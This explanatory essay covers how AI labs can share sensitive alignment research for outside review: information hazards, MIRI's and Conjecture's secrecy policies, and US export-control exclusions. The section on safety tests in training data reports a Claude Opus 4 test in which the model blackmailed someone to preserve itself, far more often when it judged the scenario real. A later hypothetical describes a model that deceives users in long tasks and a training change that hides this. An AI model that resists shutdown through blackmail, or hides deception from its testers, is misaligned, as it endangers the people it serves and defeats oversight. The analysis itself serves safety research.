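# Sharing sensitive alignment research outside the lab without spreading dangerous capabilities

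## Outside review and the risk of spreading capabilities

Outside review of AI safety research means that people who do not work for a company, and who may disagree with it, examine its findings. Most sciences get this scrutiny through publication, when a team releases its methods and data and outsiders look for flaws in the result. AI companies often publish less, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a full account of a safety study can contain details that would help someone build a stronger model or misuse an existing one. Anyone who arranges a review therefore has to get this scrutiny without causing proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people or states that did not have it.

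*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train such models from scratch or substantially extend them. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, and in reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

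Alignment researchers study whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend, and how to make it do so. An alignment finding is any result on those questions, for example that a training method reduces deception or that a popular safety test fails to detect it. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers often have to show that it will not do something, even when hostile users push it or in conditions nobody has tried. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. A capable model may also hide its faults during a test, so passing is weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge or a drug.

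### Why a company's own judgment is not enough

Outside review is useful partly because it catches ordinary problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that outsiders who rerun a company's safety tests often find mistakes in how the original team ran the test, unnoticed biases in the scoring methods, or results that shift when a question is reworded slightly. Because its members are AI developers, the Forum has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

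A frontier company also has a conflict of interest, because it competes on capability, speed and market share while deciding whether its own system is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures internal safety teams to narrow their questions or approve a release early. They also warn of groupthink, the tendency of close teams to keep doubts to themselves. They cite government institutes in Britain and the United States that examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, advocates such audits and has launched a nonprofit to promote them (Fortune, 2026). But the fixes are a matter of record, and they would be hard to explain if self-assessment were sufficient.

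Independent replication is the usual way to check scientific claims, but it seems to be rare in alignment research. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for any independent replication, third-party audit or external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. With only ten papers and one person classifying them, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent. Even then, most published alignment claims would have had no outside check.

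Unpublished findings are harder to review, since outsiders may not know they exist. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public learned of the summer 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic acknowledges more generally, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

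Company staff still know their systems far better than outsiders do, and an outsider who is free of the conflict of interest usually has too little access to say much. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential, so publishing everything would not solve the problem. They want independent experts to see those details and publish their conclusions, and a few evaluators now work inside AI companies on roughly those terms.

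### The four parts of a finding

A finding is easier to share once it is divided into parts. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, advises researchers to consider the insight, data, model, code and any user interface separately, because each can go to a different audience. For review, four parts are enough: the claim, the evidence, the method and the artefacts.

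Suppose a museum trains a small chatbot to answer questions about tickets. Its programmers reward it whenever visitors rate an answer highly, then find that it has started to agree with visitors who are wrong.

| Part | What it contains | The museum's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the researchers say is true | Rewarding high ratings made the chatbot agree with false statements |
| Evidence | The observations behind the claim | It accepted 4 of 100 false statements about opening hours before the training and 31 of 100 after |
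| Method | How the researchers got the observations | How they turned ratings into rewards, for how many rounds, and what they counted as agreement |
| Artefacts | The things they built or used | The chatbot's weights, the training code, the file of visitors' conversations |

Nothing in the table could hurt anyone. If the study used a frontier model instead of the chatbot, the claim and the two counts would still help a rival very little. But the method may then include a training recipe that took a company months to work out and the amount of computing power it used, and the artefacts would include the weights of one of the strongest models in the world. These are capability-adjacent details, meaning details in a safety study that would also help someone build or misuse a stronger model. They usually appear in the method and the artefacts.

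Sometimes the evidence itself is sensitive. A transcript of a successful attack on a model's safeguards also shows readers how to carry out the attack. A single curve can be sensitive too. After OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's. Kaplan, who noted that labs "rarely share this kind of data," wanted to help companies agree on limits to the pace of development. But researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so competitors can use the curve to see how fast Anthropic is improving.

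Awkwardly, reviewers need the method and the artefacts most. A reviewer who has only the claim and the evidence can check the arithmetic and whether the conclusion follows. To catch a mistake in how the team ran the test, the reviewer has to run it again. According to the Frontier Model Forum, that may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that researchers who study a model's internal workings often need its weights.

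### Levels of disclosure

Several arrangements fall between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. For research findings, rather than systems, the useful levels are roughly as follows.

- **One trusted reader.** A named person reads the material under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps only on the company's premises.
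- **A vetted group.** Several replicators or testers receive the sensitive material under written terms.
- **Tiered access.** Different readers get different amounts of the data and methods, according to checks on who they are and why they ask.
- **Publication with redactions.** Anyone can read the study, but the authors have removed stated passages and recorded why.
- **Full publication.** The code, the data and the test procedure appear along with the results.

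The option below the first level is to disclose nothing, as some private alignment groups have done for much of their work. Timing is a separate choice. Authors can announce now that a result exists and release the rest when a defence is ready, on a fixed date, or once another group is about to publish something similar.

Different parts of one finding can be shared at different levels of access. A company could publish the claim and the evidence, show the method to a vetted group and let one reader work with the weights on site. Navaie defends this approach by comparing it to medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects, which are what a sceptic needs, but keep their manufacturing routes secret. The comparison is imperfect because another laboratory can test a finished pill without knowing how to make it, whereas an alignment study often tests the training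 recipe itself.

A company deciding what to withhold also has motives besides safety. Partnership on AI warns that a firm could use responsible publication as a pretext for protecting its intellectual property. As a safeguard, Navaie proposes a committee for each decision, with at least one independent safety reviewer and, in most cases, an outside expert in the subject. Its members would write down who could misuse the material and in what way, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would suffice, and when to reconsider. They would also sign a public log entry stating what kind of material they had withheld. Outsiders could then challenge the decision, and a committee with some new members would have to review it again.

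Vetting readers takes work and invites accusations of gatekeeping. A company that admits only the specialists it thinks relevant may also exclude someone who would have spotted a flaw.

### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the vocabulary for this subject. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It classifies these hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can complete without further help; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a potent fact that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to find it. Three other forms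 matter less for research papers: examples that others imitate, signals that an act sends about the person behind it, and vivid descriptions.

He also sorted them by effect. In an enemy hazard, information strengthens someone who means harm. In a competitiveness hazard, it strengthens a rival, who may mean no harm. A development hazard is broader, since it arises when progress in a field creates abilities that can do damage regardless of who is competing.

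Model weights are clearly a data hazard. An idea hazard is harder for the four-part division to handle, because the claim itself is the hazard. If a company reveals only that some cheap change to training makes models much better at deceiving their testers, a competent rival learns that the change is worth paying to find. Redaction is also risky, because, as Bostrom warned, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. A public log of withheld material makes a company more accountable, but adversaries can also use it to decide where to look.

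In an AI company's documents, the same paragraph often poses both enemy hazards and competitiveness hazards, so an outsider cannot tell which of them a redaction is meant to prevent. Bostrom observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He did not try to measure how common or serious information hazards are, and wrote that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. His typology helps a reviewer notice risks, but it does not determine whether the work should be published.

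### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research does more to enable misuse or to prevent it. Their paper followed a dispute about GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, arguing that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this lesson applied to AI research.

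The two authors first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it alone or hearing it from other attackers. If so, publication does little extra harm. They reject one popular version of this argument, that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read, so the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the result but not to find it. The two authors call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what researchers publish. A strong insight helps highly capable groups that had just missed it, code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help those who could not pay for the training.

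Defenders gain from a published result if they would not have found it themselves, if it leads more people to work on a remedy, and if a good remedy exists and spreads quickly and cheaply. Software flaws are relatively easy to remedy. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws in locks are much harder to remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, building by building. Nuclear engineering is the worst case because, as Shevlane and Dafoe remark, a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

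Shevlane and Dafoe expected disclosure to help defenders less in AI than in software, because AI misuse so often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which no one can patch. Software that detects fakes might help, but using it on telephone calls could involve monitoring ordinary conversations and raise false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science.

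One objection to withholding research is that determined people will rebuild it anyway, so secrecy only handicaps defenders. Two master's students at Brown University, for example, replicated GPT-2 and published their version. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, and that rebuilding a system from a paper is much easier than having the original insight. Their answer seems right, if incomplete. GPT-2 was also small enough for two students to train, which is not true of a frontier model.

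The framework suits some alignment findings better than others. When researchers find a fault in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, they know whom to tell, and the developer can change the model for every user at once, as with a website. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) accordingly proposes a disclosure system for AI flaws modelled on the one for software. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer cannot force a repair on their copies. The study that reports the fault may also contain a training recipe, which the developer cannot patch or take back once a rival has learned it.

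## Alignment groups that kept research private

Some alignment researchers have chosen to publish very little because nobody can take back a training recipe once a rival has read it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, began keeping most of its research private in 2018. Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, adopted a more detailed secrecy policy in 2022.

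### MIRI's decision

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in the *2018 Update* (2018) that most of MIRI's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely posted their papers publicly online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to dangerous research that its reporters had seen.

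MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models through many small corrections. It hoped that systems built on those foundations would be easier to understand and direct. Soares could not predict what else the ideas might lead to. He thought they might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its discoverers could safely share it with everyone. Or they might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat but was central to discovering the methods that can. In that case, publishing them might speed up dangerous AI five or ten years later. He concluded that some releases might have to wait a very long time.

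MIRI also expected to work faster in private. Its researchers said they had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. The new policy let them share ideas with colleagues first and worry about hazards only before a wider release. Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much, since few had any use for half-formed theory.

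He still expected keeping research private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from visitors and outside scholars, and show donors that its work deserved support. He thought MIRI would probably face most of these drawbacks in full.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether his team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outside experts had never seen the theory, so they could not help him work out which explanation was right, and other groups could not learn what to avoid. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure itself, since most research this ambitious fails. MIRI also kept most of its other research private and warned that its public papers were not representative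 of the whole.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of the institute's outputs and budgets for the past several years. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, confirmed that the institute had closed its research for fear of speeding progress towards superintelligence, but said that this was not why it published no exhaustive list. The employee also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The employee may be right, but donors have very little information with which to check that judgement.

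MIRI has since turned to policy, and wants governments to restrict research by law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a draft treaty, initially between the United States and China, under which an international body would monitor some of the AI research it considers dangerous and prohibit the rest. The restrictions would cover research into training methods that greatly increase a general-purpose model's capabilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs. One precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as classified from the moment it exists. Unlike MIRI's 2018 policy, which could restrain only MIRI, the treaty would also bind competitors.

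### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Code, techniques and theories that make training faster count as hazards. Conjecture's interest in a training technique that someone else has already published also counts, because news of that interest would draw attention to the technique.

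Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before the project becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

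Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. To make an existing project secret, they had to persuade him and usually the project's leader. The company advised against withdrawing anything already public, because the attempt might attract more readers. It would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, or a colleague would if Leahy was the suspect.

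Conjecture justified the short lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each person keeps it with probability *p*, and people leak independently, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is *pⁿ*. For 30 people who are each 95 per cent reliable, that chance is 21 per cent. For a team of five it is 77 per cent, and adding three equally reliable outside reviewers lowers it to 66 per cent. The independence assumption is crude, and nobody knows the true value of *p*, but the calculation shows why a company might resist adding even trustworthy reviewers.

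The policy included few ways to check whether a secret finding was correct. Conjecture could add an outsider to a project's list but did not have to. The trusted outsiders in the table came in only when a team wanted to publish, and their job was to approve the release. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky for this role. Staff were also supposed to share secrets in speech rather than in writing where possible, which would leave a later reviewer with less to examine. Since most employees would not know how many secret projects existed, only Leahy could judge the company's research as a whole.

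Four months later, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture acknowledged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Many people had praised its secrecy policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The company kept the policy but resolved to publish everything outside its scope faster, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", because it wanted more criticism.

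### Does publishing alignment research speed up capabilities?

The argument for secrecy starts from the premise that alignment insights often make AI more capable. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, teaches models to decline harmful requests but also to write better summaries. One team that enabled models to handle longer texts wrote that it could not have done so without inspiration from interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

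Guest and colleagues nevertheless suspected that such accidental benefits are small, because so many people are already trying to make models stronger on purpose. Some alignment researchers go further and point out that AI has plenty of ideas, nearly all of which capabilities researchers ignore until someone shows that one works. On this view, a rough alignment idea is little use to a rival, but the researchers who proposed it badly need criticism, because a partial solution can fail in ways they have not imagined. The premise therefore seems strongest for methods that a team has already shown to work on large models, and weak for early theory like MIRI's. Soares thought that MIRI's theory would have little time to influence capabilities if existing methods were already close to AGI, but he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only in that case.

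Advocates of secrecy also point out that far more people and money go into capabilities research than alignment research, so a paper equally useful to both would do more for capabilities. This matters if, as Guest and colleagues argue, the aim is for safeguards to advance quickly relative to dangerous capabilities. But the number of readers in each field doesn't determine how much each reader gains. A thousand capabilities researchers might find nothing they can use in a paper, while one critic finds a mistake that invalidates it. If the paper stays secret, the group will probably miss the mistake and build on it. An error in an alignment finding can be dangerous too, since a company that wrongly believes its model is safe may release it. Guest and colleagues call this the false sense of security problem, and one of their remedies is to have external auditors assess the model.

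The remaining premise is that publication is irreversible, whereas a group that waits can still publish later. Conjecture recorded this rule under the heading "No take-back-sies". The usual reply is that someone else will probably find the result anyway, so secrecy only delays its spread. Soares partly agreed, writing that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its work and the more likely they were to duplicate it. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection that every team could reason this way still applies, and a delay can be valuable if the group uses it to finish a defence. But the delay is also irreversible, because if alignment researchers have only a few years before somebody builds AGI, they cannot recover a year spent without access to a useful result.

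These replies give a company good reason to reveal that a safety method failed, but little reason to publish any part of the finding that would serve as a working recipe for a stronger model. Other groups may be relying on the same method, and knowing only that it failed rarely helps anyone train a better model.

### Safety tests in training data

A newer argument for secrecy is that AI models can learn from published safety research. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, including papers, code, forum posts and news reports about safety tests. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that later models therefore learn how researchers look for misbehaviour and what exposed it in earlier models. It calls the accumulated material an "adversarial training manual".

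The simplest problem is that a model that has seen the test questions may score well without having improved. The essay's greater concern is that a model will recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. As evidence, it cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to preserve itself. Claude did so 6.5 per cent of the time when it concluded that the scenario was a test, and 55.1 per cent when it concluded that the scenario was real.

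This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can differ greatly depending on whether it thinks it is being tested. But Claude may have noticed that the scenario was contrived, so this isn't evidence that it learned to spot tests by training on published safety research. To find out, a developer could train two models on the same data, except with the safety literature removed for one, and compare how often each recognises a test. The essay reports no such experiment, so its claim is plausible but untested.

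Some researchers have proposed marker strings, often called canary strings, as a remedy. A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that nobody would type by accident. An author includes it in a document, and developers search their training data for it and discard every file that contains it. Outsiders can also use it as a rough check, because a model that can complete the string from its first few characters has probably trained on text that contained it.

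The scheme is voluntary, and it protects only the copies that carry the string. Someone who pastes three paragraphs of a paper into a blog post usually leaves the string out, and a journalist or forum user can explain the whole test without copying a word. The developer's filter then removes the original but keeps the discussion. The discussion may be more instructive, since the essay suggests that a model learns more from many overlapping accounts of one failure than from any single document.

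Human reviewers can read material that should stay out of training data. If a company puts a test's exact prompts and scoring rules on a site that requires a login, vetted testers can use them, and the training data for later models may mention the test but will not include its questions.

### Sharing only with groups that work on risk

Guest and colleagues also proposed a compromise between secrecy and publication for what they call dual-use alignment findings, which would help reduce large-scale risks but would also speed progress towards dangerous capabilities. They suggested that decision-makers consider sharing some of these findings only with people who work directly on safeguards for powerful AI systems. Soares had kept a similar option open in 2018, when he wrote that MIRI might one day share particular results with other closed safety groups. Guest and colleagues added that national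 AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, could pass findings between groups. By the end of 2023, Britain's institute and the Frontier Model Forum had both expressed some intention to help with such exchanges.

A company might discover a way to detect deception in a model that also makes training cheaper. It could send the full method to the institute, which would forward it to safety teams elsewhere. Somebody would have to decide which teams qualify. That decision would be awkward because many of the people who build safeguards for the strongest models work for the companies that train them, so the method would reach the firms best able to exploit it. A promise to use it only for safety would be hard to enforce, since alignment and capabilities research often need the same computers and expertise.

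Guest and colleagues warned that limited sharing goes against scientific norms of openness and would presumably make a finding harder to scrutinise and build on. They concluded that it will often be the wrong strategy. An institute could make up for some of the lost scrutiny if its own scientists reran the experiments and were free to report that the company was wrong. If it only forwarded the files, more people would know the secret without anyone being responsible for checking the finding.

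## The fundamental research exclusion

A US company that sends an unpublished method to a safety team abroad is exporting that method. The US Commerce Department regulates exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). "Technology" includes technical know-how, and the sender needs a licence to export some know-how to some destinations. Research that scientists intend to publish openly is outside the EAR. This rule, the fundamental research exclusion, lets most academics discuss their work with foreign colleagues without applying for a licence. The exclusion helps much less when a finding is too sensitive to publish.

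### From the Corson report to Reagan's directive

The exclusion came out of a Cold War dispute over whether American science was helping the Soviet military. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in a physics magazine, traced the dispute to the 1976 Bucy report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. In 1982 Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired a National Academy of Sciences study sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The Corson report concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of US technology by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

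Three years later President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It set the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security required control, federal agencies had to use classification. An agency had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant, and to review its grants periodically afterwards. It could not restrict how researchers carried out or reported unclassified work, except as provided by statute.

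The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. A frontier company's privately funded training runs fall outside it on both counts. The government also has only limited power to classify private research. The relevant rule for AI companies is the exclusion in the EAR, which is wider.

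### What "published" means

The current wording of the exclusion is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that administers the regulations (EAR). It has jurisdiction over material that is "subject to the EAR", which includes nearly everything in the United States unless a rule excludes it. Whether such material needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so they do not need a licence under it.

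Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material in a public library, at an open conference or on a public website can qualify, as can a subscription journal if anyone can subscribe. But an institute that releases safety tests only to applicants it has vetted has not published them. Releasing the tests on a site where anyone can register would probably qualify, unless users had to promise not to pass them on. That promise might keep the tests out of training data, but it also restricts further dissemination.

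The same section lets authors send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to co-authors, editors and journal reviewers in any country if they intend the information to become public once the journal accepts it. They may send it on the same terms to organisers of open conferences and to researchers conducting fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

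The exclusion therefore covers ordinary peer review, even though reviewers read the manuscript in confidence. But if an alignment team submits a paper along with a training recipe meant only for the reviewers, the exclusion covers the paper but not the recipe, because the team does not intend to publish the recipe.

A few files remain subject to the EAR even after publication. The online edition of the rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, lists certain encryption software and files ready to load into a machine tool or similar equipment to make a firearm's frame or receiver. The August 2026 text does not list model weights, although one could argue that they, like the firearm files, are very close to being the product itself. A company that posts its weights for anyone to download has published them.

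### What "intended to be published" means

Section 734.8 covers results that are not yet public. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions to protect proprietary information or national security. The researchers must also intend to publish the particular technology or software, a condition they legally meet to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction.

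Other people may still read the paper before publication. Whether the researchers keep the exclusion depends on why those people read it and what control they have over it.

| Who reviews the paper, and why | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| Anyone, solely to protect patent rights, with only a temporary delay | Researchers keep it |
| A sponsor, solely to catch proprietary information that it gave the researchers | Researchers keep it |
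| A federal agency or federally funded research centre, under its own system for its own scientists | Researchers keep it |
| The US government, because the researchers volunteered | Researchers keep it if they follow the review and any resulting controls |
| The US government, as a condition of funding, with a right to refuse publication | Researchers lack it until they have met the conditions and are free to publish |
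| A sponsor that can withhold the results themselves | Researchers lack it while the restriction lasts |

The University of California warns its researchers that it no longer treats research as fundamental if a sponsor will use its review to consider whether to withhold the results, as in the last row.

The permitted kinds of review do not include review for misuse risks, unless the government conducts it. If the publication committee that Navaie proposed could only advise, authors would remain free to publish and would keep the exclusion, but they would probably lose it if the committee could block a paper. The test for intent requires freedom to publish "without restriction", whatever the reason for the restriction, so it would probably not help them to argue that preventing misuse is neither a proprietary reason nor a national security one.

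A researcher, institution or company can also give up the exclusion by deciding to restrict part of the results. That part then becomes subject to the EAR if it falls within the regulations' general scope. It qualifies for the exclusion again once every restriction has expired or been removed. A planned delay is harder to classify. Researchers who withhold an attack for 90 days while a developer repairs its model may fully intend to publish, and may be free to do so at any time. But if they have promised the developer to wait, they are not free to publish until day 90. Section 734.8 permits a temporary delay for patents but has no equivalent for safety repairs.

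The exclusion also does not release researchers from other agreements. An older set of official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes a question about a paper written under an Energy Department grant that required clearance before publication. The answer was that sending the paper out was not subject to the EAR, but publishing it in breach of the grant could still bring penalties under other laws.

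### Research inside companies

Company research can qualify. The EAR used to cover it in a separate paragraph, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) preserves. Research by a business's scientists counted as fundamental as soon as, and to the extent that, they were free to publish the results without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons or because of specific national security controls. The company could still check a paper for proprietary information it had given the scientists. BIS replaced this wording with the present definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The new definition has no condition about who employs the researchers, and an official note refers to companies that decide to restrict their results, which would be pointless if company research could never qualify.

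A researcher at an AI company who needs a manager's approval to publish is not free to do so until the company approves the paper. After that, the researcher can send it to reviewers in any country, even if it will not appear for months. Before approval, the researcher may have to rely on the provision for sponsors. An older official answer, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), refers to "your employer or another sponsor", so an employer that checks only for its own proprietary information can probably use that provision, but also deciding whether the findings would help a competitor is a different kind of review.

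The State Department has separate rules for weapons and military technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They also exclude fundamental research, but only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, whereas under the EAR it can take place anywhere. A company therefore cannot use the ITAR's version, although it can rely on a separate exclusion for information already in the public domain. The State and Commerce Departments revised some of their definitions together in 2016, but only Commerce rewrote "fundamental research" and "published", according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS and DDTC Finalize Export Control Definitions*. Most alignment findings have nothing to do with the ITAR, but it might cover a study of a model built to guide missiles.

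### Why confidential review is awkward

Under these rules, sharing research in confidence can bring heavier legal duties than publishing it. If a company posts a training recipe on a public website, the recipe is no longer subject to the EAR. If the company instead shows it in confidence to one outside reviewer in another country, the recipe remains subject to the EAR and the company may need a licence.

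This makes sense because an export licence cannot keep a foreign government from reading something in a public library, and Reagan's policy was meant to protect open science. A confidential review is not open science, and the information is still secret enough for a control to have some effect. But a company that fears the licensing rules may show the finding to nobody, or only to Americans.

Information that does not meet the EAR's definition of "technology" is not subject to the regulations, so it does not need the exclusion. The definition covers roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The claim that a popular safety test fails to detect deception, and the counts behind that claim, would rarely meet it, but a training recipe probably would. So a company can usually discuss the claim and much of the evidence with a foreign reviewer, but the method and artefacts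 the reviewer needs to rerun the study are more likely to be subject to the regulations.

Even then, the reviewer may not need a licence. Material that is subject to the EAR but not on Commerce's list of controlled items often doesn't require one. Somebody still has to classify the material and check where the reviewer is and what country they come from, because showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Because BIS has jurisdiction over the material, it can impose a licence requirement later.

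The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. Controlled technology or software that someone supplies for the research remains controlled even when a university uses it. If a company lends its weights and proprietary training code to a professor who publishes every result, the weights and code remain subject to the EAR. The exception is material that the company shares with researchers and also intends to make public.

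### A university studies an unreleased model

Suppose a company lends a university team the weights of an unreleased model, its training code, and a description of its training recipe. The company believes the recipe makes the model honest. The team finds that the model is honest in short conversations but deceives its users during long tasks. The team also discovers an inexpensive change to the training that makes the deception much harder to detect.

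The team writes a 30-page paper. Under the contract, the company has 60 days to delete any passage it considers sensitive. It deletes four pages that describe its recipe and two that explain the team's discovery, and lets the team publish the remaining 24.

During those 60 days, the team is not free to publish anything, so any technology in the draft is subject to the EAR. A team member who emails the draft to a co-author in another country may need a licence, although the same email would have been fine without the deletion clause. When the company finishes, the restriction on the 24 pages ends and they become eligible for the exclusion, even before a journal accepts them. Once the paper appears, they also count as published.

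The six deleted pages stay subject to the EAR. If the company later allows the team to publish the two pages on its discovery, those pages can regain the exclusion, since the discovery came from the research. The recipe belongs to the company and did not come from the research, so it stops being subject to the EAR only if the company makes it public. The weights and the training code were subject to the EAR before the project began, and the study does not change that.

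A narrower clause would have let the company review the paper only to delete proprietary information it had supplied. The exclusion permits that kind of review if the company counts as a sponsor of the research.

| Material | The company may delete anything | The company may delete only what it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The team's results during the review | Subject to the EAR | Outside the EAR |
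| The paper after the review | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| The four pages on the company's recipe | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |
| The two pages on the team's discovery | Subject until the company lets the team publish them | Outside the EAR; the company cannot delete them |
| The weights and training code | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |

The university has good reason to insist on the narrow clause. An administrator who follows the University of California's guidance would not treat any of the project as fundamental research once the company could withhold results, and foreign students might then need licences to work on it. Section 734.8 itself applies "to the extent that" researchers are free to publish, which suggests judging the paper passage by passage.

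However, the narrow clause creates a safety risk, because the company cannot stop the team from publishing a method for hiding deception, even if everyone involved later agrees that it is dangerous. The team could choose to withhold those two pages, which would then become subject to the EAR, but the rest of the paper's status would not change. Those pages most need a second opinion, because a mistaken belief that deception is easy to hide could lead other groups to abandon a test that works. The team could get that opinion from a US citizen in the next building without an export, but before sending the pages to a specialist in London, it would have to find out whether it needed a licence.

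### China's draft rules

China is considering a narrower exemption for public research. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper.

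The main difference from the US rule is the word "already." The American exclusion also protects unpublished results that researchers are free to publish, while the Chinese exemption does not. A Chinese team with a new method on the list could send foreigners its old papers, but it would need some other permission to send its next manuscript.

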